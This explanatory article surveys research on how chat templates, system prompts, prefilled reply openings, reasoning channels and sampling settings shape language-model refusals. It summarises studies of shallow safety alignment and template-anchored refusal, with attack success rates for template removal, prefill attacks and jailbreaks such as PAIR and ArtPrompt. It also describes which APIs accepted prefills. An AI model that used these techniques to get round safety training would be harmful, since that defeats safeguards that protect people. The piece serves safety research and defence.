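# How the Safety of Language Models Depends on Chat Templates, System Prompts and Deployment Settings

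## How a conversation becomes the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers turn such models into assistants through further training, which also teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The refusals come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but replies also depend on how the model is deployed. The company that serves a model puts each message into a fixed text format, usually adds instructions that the user never sees, sets how software picks each next piece of text, and may run a filter over the result. The *deployment configuration* is everything around the weights that shapes a reply.

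Safety depends on the configuration because a model learns to refuse in one configuration and people then run it in many others. People may change the configuration with harmless intent, as when a shop gives its assistant a name and a cheerful character. It may also change by mistake, as when software applies the wrong format, or through an attack. What a developer can do about these changes depends largely on how it distributes the model. With a *hosted API*, callers send requests to the provider's servers, and the provider decides what they may set. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights and choose the whole configuration.

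### One sequence of tokens

Models work on *tokens*, numbered pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Most of Qwen's vocabulary, 151,643 entries, represents pieces of text like these. A few other entries are *control tokens*, which represent no text and instead mark structure, such as the end of a document or the start or end of a turn in a conversation.

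A model of this type predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used Transformers library, emphasizes that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation reaches the serving software as a list of messages, each with a *role* (who is speaking) and content. The *chat template* is the fixed format that turns this list into a single sequence, usually with control tokens around each message.

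Most templates have a system role, a user role and an assistant role. The system role contains the *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that normally comes before the conversation. The *operator*, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, usually writes it. The user role contains the person's messages, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format named harmony, which has five roles. Its system message contains an identity line, dates and the desired amount of reasoning, while a separate developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. Tool messages return the results of programs the model has called. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

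The format itself doesn't enforce that ranking. The application always sets the role, while the model generates the content and the signal that its turn is over, as OpenAI (2024) noted in the first version of its public rules for model behaviour. A role is a label in the sequence, and any authority it has over the reply comes from training. System messages don't have to come first. Since May 2026, callers of Claude Opus 4.8 can also insert them after a user's turn, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026).

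### The same conversation in two formats

In a short conversation, taken mostly from an example in OpenAI's guide, a system prompt gives today's date. The user asks what 2 + 2 is, the assistant answers 4, and the user then asks about 9 / 2.

In Qwen's template, the sequence starts with a control token that opens a turn, followed by the word "system", a line break, the sentence with the date, and a control token that closes the turn. The template frames the first question, the answer and the second question in the same way, but replaces "system" with "user" for the questions and "assistant" for the answer. The input then ends with another opening token, the word "assistant" and a line break, with no closing token. Whatever the model generates next is the assistant's turn only because of its position in the sequence.

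The plain-text version, which Anthropic's older text-completion interface used, has no control tokens. The date comes first, without a label. Each question follows a blank line and "Human:", and each answer follows a blank line and "Assistant:". The input ends with a final "Assistant:", and the reply begins right after the colon. These labels are ordinary words, so a user can type them into a message as easily as the software can. Control tokens sit outside ordinary text, and careful software can keep users from writing them. Some researchers remove more of the formatting. For the "non-chat" format in their experiments, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed all of a model's control tokens and passed it the raw text.

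The few tokens that open the assistant's turn are called the *generation prompt*. Without them, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates signal the start of a reply differently. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral's template encloses each user message in a pair of markers and has none for the assistant, so the closing marker also signals the model to reply. Zephyr's template puts a role marker before every message. Hugging Face expects such models to perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The format also affects whether a model refuses a request, largely by influencing the first words of its reply.

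The conversation finally reaches the model as a sequence of numbers. In OpenAI's sample code, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, followed by 200002, the control token that ends a reply. The software stops generating text when the model produces that number.

The model keeps nothing between turns. For each new question, the software sends the whole conversation again, including the old reply, and edits the record as it does so. In harmony, it replaces the end-of-reply token with the ordinary end-of-message token and normally drops the reasoning that led to the earlier answer. Whoever assembles the input can therefore include, as the model's "previous" reply, text that the model never produced, and that text shifts the probabilities of everything after it. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) centres its analysis on this consequence.

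For a while, outsiders often had to guess the right format. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) studied eight open models. Only four had a paper that described the training template, and only five had a template configuration among the uploaded files. A template now usually comes with the weights, though hosts and local programs still sometimes apply a faulty one.

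### What post-training does

Training on a huge body of general text produces a *base model*, which has not yet been trained on any chat template. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, usually in the two stages that Budathoki and colleagues outline. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, which can include harmful requests answered with a refusal. In the alignment stage, the model typically writes replies, people or other models rate them, and training makes replies like the better-rated ones more likely. Some methods skip the separate rating step and learn directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Developers normally use one template throughout post-training. Hugging Face recommends formatting training data with the model's own template so that the tokens match, and OpenAI, which trained gpt-oss on the harmony template, warns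 that the models won't work correctly without it.

Post-training makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request after one kind of sequence, which has the chat template's markers, a certain sort of system prompt or none, and an assistant turn that has only just opened. After other kinds of sequence, the model refuses only as far as that training generalises. Combining the right template or plain text, a system prompt or none, a pre-written opening for the reply or none, and three temperature settings already gives 24 configurations (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and an operator can write any system prompt. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every context that arises in real use.

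Tests tend to be just as narrow. Budathoki and colleagues tested every model in its standard chat template, including the models they had trained without it, because developers recommend that format for actual use. This was a sensible choice for studying training, but it leaves open how the same models would behave in any other format.

### The other parts of the configuration

A *prefill* is text that the caller places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. When the software applies the chat template, it leaves off the token that would close the assistant's turn. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for older Claude models, describes ordinary uses, including skipping preambles, forcing a format such as JSON and keeping a role-play character consistent.

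The *reasoning channel* is the part of a reply, between its own control tokens, where a reasoning model works before it answers. OpenAI tells developers not to show gpt-oss's reasoning to users, because the company did not train the reasoning to the same safety standard as the final answer. Templates can also write into this channel. LFM3-Omni-2B does no reasoning, and Liquid AI's *Chat template* for it opens every assistant turn with an empty reasoning block, which amounts to a small prefill.

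*Sampling settings* control how software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens. Top-p limits it to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or replies and can block them. Since it works outside the conversation, it can stop a harmful answer when the chat model fails to refuse the request.

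Who controls each of these parts depends on how a person reaches the model.

| Part | Consumer app | Hosted API | Third-party host of an open-weight model | Local run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Provider | Provider | Host | User |
| System prompt | Provider; users can often add custom instructions | Operator, beneath anything the provider adds | Operator; the host's template may add a default | User |
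| Prefill | Provider | Operator, if the provider accepts it | Operator, if the host accepts it | User |
| Reasoning channel | Provider; users can sometimes choose how much reasoning | Provider; operators often set the amount and on a few APIs can edit the text | Host decides what operators may set or edit | User |
| Sampling settings | Provider | Operator, within the provider's limits | Operator, within the host's limits | User |
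| Safety classifier | Provider | Provider; operators can add their own | Host, if it runs one; operators can add their own | User, if they install one |

The hosted-API column is the least settled, and some providers have recently removed options. When Claude Haiku 5.5 launched in October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned developers that sampling settings and prefills that had worked on the previous Haiku could now return an error. On Claude Opus 5.5, callers cannot turn reasoning off or easily tamper with it. Anthropic returns the reasoning as encrypted blocks, which callers send back with each new message. For some accounts and models, the API returns an error if anyone has changed the system prompt or the messages before such a block. It also rejects edits to the blocks themselves, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

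Other providers give callers different kinds of control. OpenAI lets them choose the reasoning effort on a scale from none to max, though not every model supports every value. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's main endpoints ignore any assistant turn that a caller tries to leave open, while DeepSeek's API has a reasoning field that callers can fill in. Google's native endpoint for Gemini 3 no longer accepts prefills, but a second endpoint, which exists for compatibility with OpenAI's software, still accepted them when Brůna and colleagues tested it. Both endpoints served the same model, so the difference came from the serving software.

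An intermediary can also affect which settings reach the model. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, so setting a low temperature there has no effect. Someone running a model locally has no such intermediary and can change the template directly. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community page with replacement templates for Qwen models, explains how to swap the template in popular programs. In LM Studio, the user pastes the new text into a settings box and saves.

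### How researchers count refusals

To compare configurations, researchers send a model the same harmful requests under each one and count the results. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, useful answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful, useful answers}}{\text{harmful requests sent}}$$

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. On harmful requests, the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor useful to someone with bad intentions. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request. Testers measure false refusals on a separate set of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so neither the attack success rate nor the false refusal rate means much alone. False refusals also affect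 billing. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged customers for refusals that arrive before any output only in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives.

Earlier studies often decided whether a reply was harmful by searching for stock phrases. Lin and colleagues labeled every reply without an apology or some other refusal phrase as harmful, then checked 80 replies by hand and found 74 labeled correctly. This method labels gibberish as harmful because it contains no refusal, and their manual review found some. Brůna and colleagues instead used a *judge model*, a language model that scores each reply in place of a person. It scored a reply as a hit if the answer was sufficiently malicious, a partial hit if the tested model produced more than a sentence of malicious content before breaking off, and a miss if it refused immediately. Only hits counted toward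 the attack success rate. Before judging, they removed the prefilled text from each reply so that the tested model was not scored on words the tester had supplied.

One of the three then rescored 100 replies and matched the judge's score exactly on 92, with almost all the others differing by one step on the scale. The agreement is decent, but the check covered only one type of attack on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also the judge. It is weaker evidence of how well the judge scored the other two models.

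The measured attack success rate also depends on the choice of requests. Budathoki and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before any further training, on four standard collections of harmful requests and found rates of 2.98% on AdvBench, 7.25% on JailbreakBench, 12.18% on HarmBench and 26.72% on SORRY-Bench. Part of the spread may come from the judges, since the first two tests used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and the other two used the benchmarks' own judges. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the useful evidence comes from comparisons within one study, with the same requests and the same judge. Even then, small differences mean little, because with 100 requests and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can move the result by about ten points in either direction.

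The tester also chooses the configuration. The lm-evaluation-harness document *Chat templates* describes an open-source testing program in which the tester can set the chat template, the system prompt and a fixed opening for the reply. Two teams can test the same weights on the same requests with different settings and publish different scores. Readers can reconcile those scores only if both teams report their settings.

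## Why refusals depend on the template and the first words of a reply

Settings can change a refusal rate this much because, in ordinary chat models, a refusal depends on very few tokens, namely the first words of the reply and the template markers just before them. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, whose internals outsiders can inspect and edit. This explanation applies less well to reasoning models.

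### The first few tokens

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To see how much those few words matter, the team tested the base versions of the same two models, which have had no safety training. They started each reply with a refusal phrase and let the base model continue. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

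| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base models looked about as safe as the safety-trained versions did without a supplied opening (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). Base models learn to continue ordinary text, in which a passage that starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to provide the thing in question. They haven't learned which requests to refuse, and would presumably refuse a harmless question too if given the same opening. Since only the opening changed, the result shows that a refusal opening is enough to make most of the rest of the reply safe. A developer could therefore get a good safety score by teaching a model little more than how to begin its replies.

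Whether developers' training had actually done this is a separate matter, and Qi and colleagues examined it by comparing each safety-trained model with its base version, one token position at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

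$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $\pi(v \mid x, y_{<k})$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$ after the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For $y$, the team used harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the 330 requests. Refusals would have been uninformative, because both models continue a refusal in much the same way once it has begun. Partway through a harmful answer, a thoroughly trained model should still tend to break off while the base model should not, so the divergence should stay high.

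In both model families, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. As an invented example, suppose the safety-trained model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.96 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.02. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the divergence is about 3.6. If the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02 twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence is below 0.02, and safety training has hardly changed what the model will write next.

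Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety alignment*. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training can push the whole product to nearly zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the answer's first token. The second factor can stay close to 1. Anything that gets a reply past its first token then exposes the part that training left alone, whether that is a prefill, which took these models from almost no harmful answers to more than half, or an unlucky random draw.

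The KL curve alone doesn't prove that refusals depend on the early tokens, but a fine-tuning experiment in the same paper comes closer to proving it. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the team repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate ended at 4.6%. For Gemma, the penalty reduced the rate after fine-tuning from 81.6% to 1.9%.

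This evidence comes from only two families of 7B models, both now old, but work on Meta's later Llama 3 models agrees with it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes the predictions of a second, safety-trained model into the first steps of a reply. On a Llama-3.1-8B model that refused 17.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the method's search procedure alone raised refusals to 30.4%, and mixing over three tokens raised them to 92.7%. Mixing beyond six tokens added only about 3.9 points, measured on AdvBench and HarmBench together. These figures need some caution because refusals were counted by matching phrases, which favours any method that produces a refusal opening. *SafeSteer* (2026) tried to locate the tokens that carry safety in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found mostly line breaks and other formatting, which it attributed to guardrails on the very first output tokens.

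A token's influence on safety may depend more on when the model fixes it than on where it appears in the reply. Diffusion language models fill in a reply over several rounds of denoising and need not write from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that in these models, the tokens fixed in the earliest rounds had the strongest influence on safety, and that tokens fixed in each later round had less.

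### The tokens between the request and the reply

A chat template puts a few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Llama 3's format uses five: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that announce the assistant, and a double line break. Mistral's uses only the closing marker. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call this part of the prompt the *template region* and argue that chat models base their refusals largely on information collected in it, a pattern they name *template-anchored safety alignment*. They studied six models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

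They first studied *attention heads*, the components of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and the weights indicate where it draws information from. The team paired harmful and harmless requests of equal length and measured each head's attention from the last token before the reply. Attention tended to shift from the request to the template region when the request was harmful. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average head's share for the request was 0.05 lower with harmful requests than with harmless ones, and its share for the template region was 0.045 higher. One head focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

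This is a correlation, and not a uniform one. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the request's share of attention fell by 0.178, but the template region's share rose by only 0.025. Most of the attention lost by the request went to the first token of the input, which often receives unused attention.

The causal evidence comes from *activation patching*, which swaps part of a model's internal state for the corresponding part from another run. The team ran a harmless request, stored what the heads read from each position, and inserted it while the model processed a harmful request of the same length. They patched the template region and the request separately, each time checking whether a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, now predicted that the model would comply.

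Patching the template region in a small number of heads moved the prediction far towards compliance, while patching the request moved it little. In most of the models, a large gap remained however many heads the team patched for the request. The request still affects the reply, because the template tokens already hold a summary of it by the time the model has processed them. The last step before the reply draws on that summary much more than on the original words.

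The probe could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead of a coming refusal, because the team trained it on harmful requests, which the models refuse, and harmless ones, which they answer. They therefore also let the models write full answers. Throughout each answer, they replaced the information at the template positions, in a chosen share of heads, with information from a harmless request, leaving the user's message unchanged. On requests from HarmBench, the models then complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreak methods, or more often. The two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of those methods well, complied notably more often. One reply to a harmful request began with "A simple math problem!" before complying, apparently because the harmless request had leaked into it.

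This is the strongest result in the paper because the experiment changes only the template region and measures what the model writes. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted API could not run it.

The team also used a probe to estimate how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal state looked harmful at each template position during jailbreak attempts. Successful attacks lowered this rate at every position. In failed attacks, the rate at the last few positions started low, then rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of a plain harmful request. These results fit the idea that jailbreaks work by disrupting the template region, but they don't establish it, because the team observed the attacks without controlling them.

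### Detaching refusal from the template

If a refusal depends on a check just before the reply, one remedy is to keep checking while the model writes. Leong and colleagues found that a harmfulness probe trained at a template position in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also distinguished harmful from harmless text over the first 50 tokens of a reply. They ran such a probe on every new token, and when its score crossed a threshold, they added the harmfulness signal back into the model's state, which triggers a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with under each of three attacks.

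| Model | Attack | Unmodified | With the check during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | AIM (a fixed role-play prompt) | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | AmpleGCG (generated suffixes) | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

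The reductions are large, but the test favored the method. The team chose the probe and set its threshold using harmful replies from PAIR and AmpleGCG, two of the three attacks in the test, although on different requests. The drop in AIM's success on Gemma is better evidence because AIM was not used to make those choices. The comparison covers only attacks, so it does not show how often the method causes false refusals. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, since the weights keep whatever shortcut they learned. They also warn that some models may not have the problem, for instance because their training data happened to include examples that counter it.

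Later work also found that these tokens matter, but it explains their role differently. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that every model it tested refused fewer harmful requests when the tokens after the user's message were missing. Its interventions also separated two signals that Leong and colleagues' probes had mixed together. The last token of the request carries a signal that the request is harmful, and the template tokens carry the signal to refuse. If so, a model without the template tokens may still detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

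*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of replies and read the model's state there. The longer a reply had run, the easier it was to tell at those tokens whether it was harmful. This held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, which makes it less likely that template anchoring is a quirk of a few small models. The paper found the signal overwhelmingly in the inserted tokens and not in the generated text. That is hard to reconcile with Leong and colleagues' check, which reads the signal from the generated text. Both could be true if the signal in ordinary reply tokens is weaker but still strong enough for a threshold to detect.

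### Why training in one format rewards both shortcuts

Post-training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after the first words of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example replies, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In the alignment stage, raters score the model's own replies. Once the model starts nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, raters see almost no harmful beginnings to penalise. Qi and colleagues proposed this explanation and partly tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The model's divergence from the base model then increased at later positions in the reply too.

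Two papers offer explanations based on the mathematics of training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a model already continues a refusal consistently once it has begun, so its predictions at later positions respond only weakly to changes in the weights. Training updates then act mainly on the tokens that start the refusal. The base-model results above support the premise that models already continue a refusal once it has begun. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that the token-by-token loss in all the common training methods produces stronger updates for early tokens, whatever the data. If that were the main cause, changing the training examples shouldn't help much, but it helped a good deal in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

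The other shortcut comes from the fixed template. When post-training uses a single template, the same tokens come directly before the reply in every example, whatever the user has written. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of those tokens. It can therefore do well on every training example by collecting signs of harm at these positions and turning them into a refusal. No example penalises it for failing to refuse when the tokens are absent, so training can't distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests in general from one that refuses them only when those tokens follow.

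Leong and colleagues didn't train any models, so this last argument is an inference from how models behave after training. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on a single format and another on many, then repeat the patching on both. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a way to find the tokens at fault in reasoning models. The method presents the same harmful request without the template, with part of it and with all of it, holds the model's reasoning fixed, and measures which input tokens have an outsized influence on the refusal.

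### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, so its first tokens are no longer the first tokens of its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether such models still decide to refuse before they start writing. They used four open models: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model's output), Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five passages of reasoning and five answers from each passage.

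In all four models, the outcome depended on which passage the model had written, so it was not fixed in advance. Holding one passage fixed made the answers to a request vary much less, and gpt-oss-20b's answers hardly varied at all. This is causal evidence against applying the 2024 diagnosis unchanged to reasoning models.

The team then examined 32 requests per model for which different reasoning led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. Two openings had almost the same meaning but differed in whether they presented the question as someone else's. One led to refusal in all 15 continuations, and the other to nearly full compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the second distilled model. The outcome therefore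 still depended on a few early tokens, but these were now in the reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome emerged gradually. Both findings come from requests chosen because the model's decision varied, so they are weaker evidence about the many requests that gpt-oss-20b refused every time.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) place the critical point at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every position. In reasoning models with weak safety behaviour, the predicted probability rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped abruptly at the template tokens that close it. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling some of these reduced attack success rates to below 10%. This intervention shows that the heads play a causal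 role, while the probe's curve is only a measurement. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, both safer models, showed little or no drop. Three of the paper's researchers also worked on the template-region study, so it isn't an independent replication. Its findings also differ, because the refusal signal disappears at the template tokens in these reasoning models, whereas those tokens carry the refusal in ordinary chat models.

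Both papers studied the same two distilled DeepSeek models but reached different conclusions about when a reply is settled. The probe may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning could reflect a harmful topic rather than an upcoming refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring finished answers, but only on requests where the model wavered. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried to disable refusal by removing a single direction from the models' internal states, which works reliably on ordinary chat models. Compliance rose in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models, and the reasoning models typically lost between 5% and 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests. Refusal seems to be more entangled with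 the other abilities of these models.

The training method can also change where in a model's output safety training has its effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request, commit to a decision, and only then reply. The divergence between the safety-trained and untrained versions is then no longer concentrated in the first tokens, but spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper claims that this removes the single point that attackers exploit, which seems too strong. In its own tests, overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, though training had also made the text after the decision safer. Someone who can edit the model's output partway through can still target the decision, which comes a little later than the first tokens.

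## What happens when the chat template is removed or altered

If chat models' refusals depend largely on the template tokens just before the reply, changing those tokens should weaken the refusals, and in most of the models researchers have tested, it does. But the size of the effect varies greatly, and a change that breaks one model's refusals may leave another's intact.

### No template

Without a template, the model receives only the user's words, with no tokens to mark them as a user's message or to show where a reply should begin. If the text asks for three French rivers, the model might continue with an answer, a second question (as in a school worksheet), or more of the request.

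To measure the effect on refusals, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to four open and four commercial models. In a *format mismatch*, they removed the template or replaced it with either ChatML, a format from OpenAI, or the simpler format of Vicuna, an open chat model. In a *message overflow*, a kind of prefill, they kept the right template but supplied the first words of a compliant reply. The table shows the share of requests that got an answer Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful. A dash marks a model's own template.

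| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template | Own template, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | – | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | – | 77.7% | 51.0% |

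Removing the template raised the rate in all five models. GPT-3.5 is in the table only because Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own API, let callers write the whole input. Google's and Anthropic's APIs applied the template themselves, so Jiang and colleagues could test Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus only with a supplied opening. A fixed opening raised Gemini's rate from 2.1% to 83.5% and Claude 3 Opus's from 0% to 24.2%. Claude 2.1's rate was only 8.5% with the same opening, but 83.1% with openings tailored to each request.

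Llama-2's fairly low rate in the table, 12.7%, is for plain requests only. Jiang and colleagues also tested existing jailbreak methods with the template removed. GPTFuzzer, which automatically varies human-written jailbreak prompts, got harmful answers from Llama-2 on 7.3% of requests with the template and 83.3% without it. For ArtPrompt, which disguises sensitive words as pictures made of characters, the rate rose from 5.8% to 94.0%. Llama-2's resistance to these jailbreaks evidently depended heavily on the template, which the results for plain requests didn't show.

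In the paper, removing the template made the first ten tokens of the harmful text about ten billion times more probable, averaged over 50 requests. A model trained to refuse gives such text a tiny probability to begin with, so it may still be unlikely after that increase. The attack success rates are therefore a better guide to the effect of removing the template.

### Lost safety and lost competence

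A model without its template may also stop refusing because it no longer answers properly. Jiang and colleagues scored every reply twice, once with Llama Guard 2 and once by searching for refusal phrases. Without a template, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 40.4% as harmful. About half of the replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful by Llama Guard's standard. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful would have more than doubled the measured rate of harm.

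*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures both the safety and the general knowledge that the same models, some of them newer, lose when the template is removed. It counts harmful answers to AdvBench and tests general knowledge with 1,140 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model, no template | Harmful answers | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.54% | 6.99% |
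| DeepSeek-7B | 73.08% | 6.62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.85% | 1.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.78% | 22.65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.12% | 30.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.50% | 3.58% |

With their own templates, all of these models gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the requests, except DeepSeek-7B at 11.73%. Models that lost more of their refusals did not necessarily lose more accuracy. DeepSeek-7B lost most of its refusals and little of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions much less accurately but became hardly more harmful. Llama-3 lost many of its refusals and much of its accuracy. In one example, it answered a harmful request by repeating a meaningless phrase, and the team did not count such replies as harmful. Even so, it gave harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests. That is close to the 65.4% of replies without a refusal phrase in Jiang and colleagues' test, and somewhat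 above the 50.0% that Llama Guard judged harmful.

The small numbers in the table mean little. Shen and colleagues scored the answers with a set of rules. When they checked these rules against 520 hand-labeled replies, the rules wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones, so Qwen2.5's 5.78% could be mostly scoring error. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether a model can write the long, coherent answer that someone with a harmful request would want.

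### Missing parts of the template

Software can also leave out only some of the template's tokens. If the ones after the user's message are missing, the input contains an unfinished user turn and no marker for the start of a reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that, on AdvBench, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 100.0% of requests with the full template and 85.3% without those last tokens. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

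These rates, which also come from matching refusal phrases, can be roughly compared with Jiang and colleagues' results. Llama-2 did not refuse 14.7% of requests when only the few tokens between the request and the reply were missing, and 17.1% when the whole template was removed. For Llama-3, the figures were 41.1% and 65.4%. The comparison is inexact because the two teams used different set-ups, but most of the damage from removing a template seems to come from losing those few tokens, as the account of template-anchored refusals would predict.

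Budathoki and colleagues removed other parts of the chat template, one kind at a time, from three small models. Their paper is mainly about further training, but they ran the same tests on the models as released. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. Boundary tokens mark where the sequence or a turn starts and ends.

| Model as released | Full template | No boundary tokens | No role markers | Request alone |
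|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.18% | 16.38% | 22.31% | 35.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 11.56% | 15.69% | 17.81% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.69% | 32.44% | 48.75% | 32.13% |

Llama gives harmful answers more often as more of the template is removed, as one might expect. Qwen is less safe with a template that lacks only its role markers than with no template at all. Budathoki and colleagues don't explain this, beyond noting that the released models are very sensitive to these formats. One guess is that the partial template still prompts Qwen to respond helpfully, as it would in a conversation, but without the part that would normally trigger a refusal.

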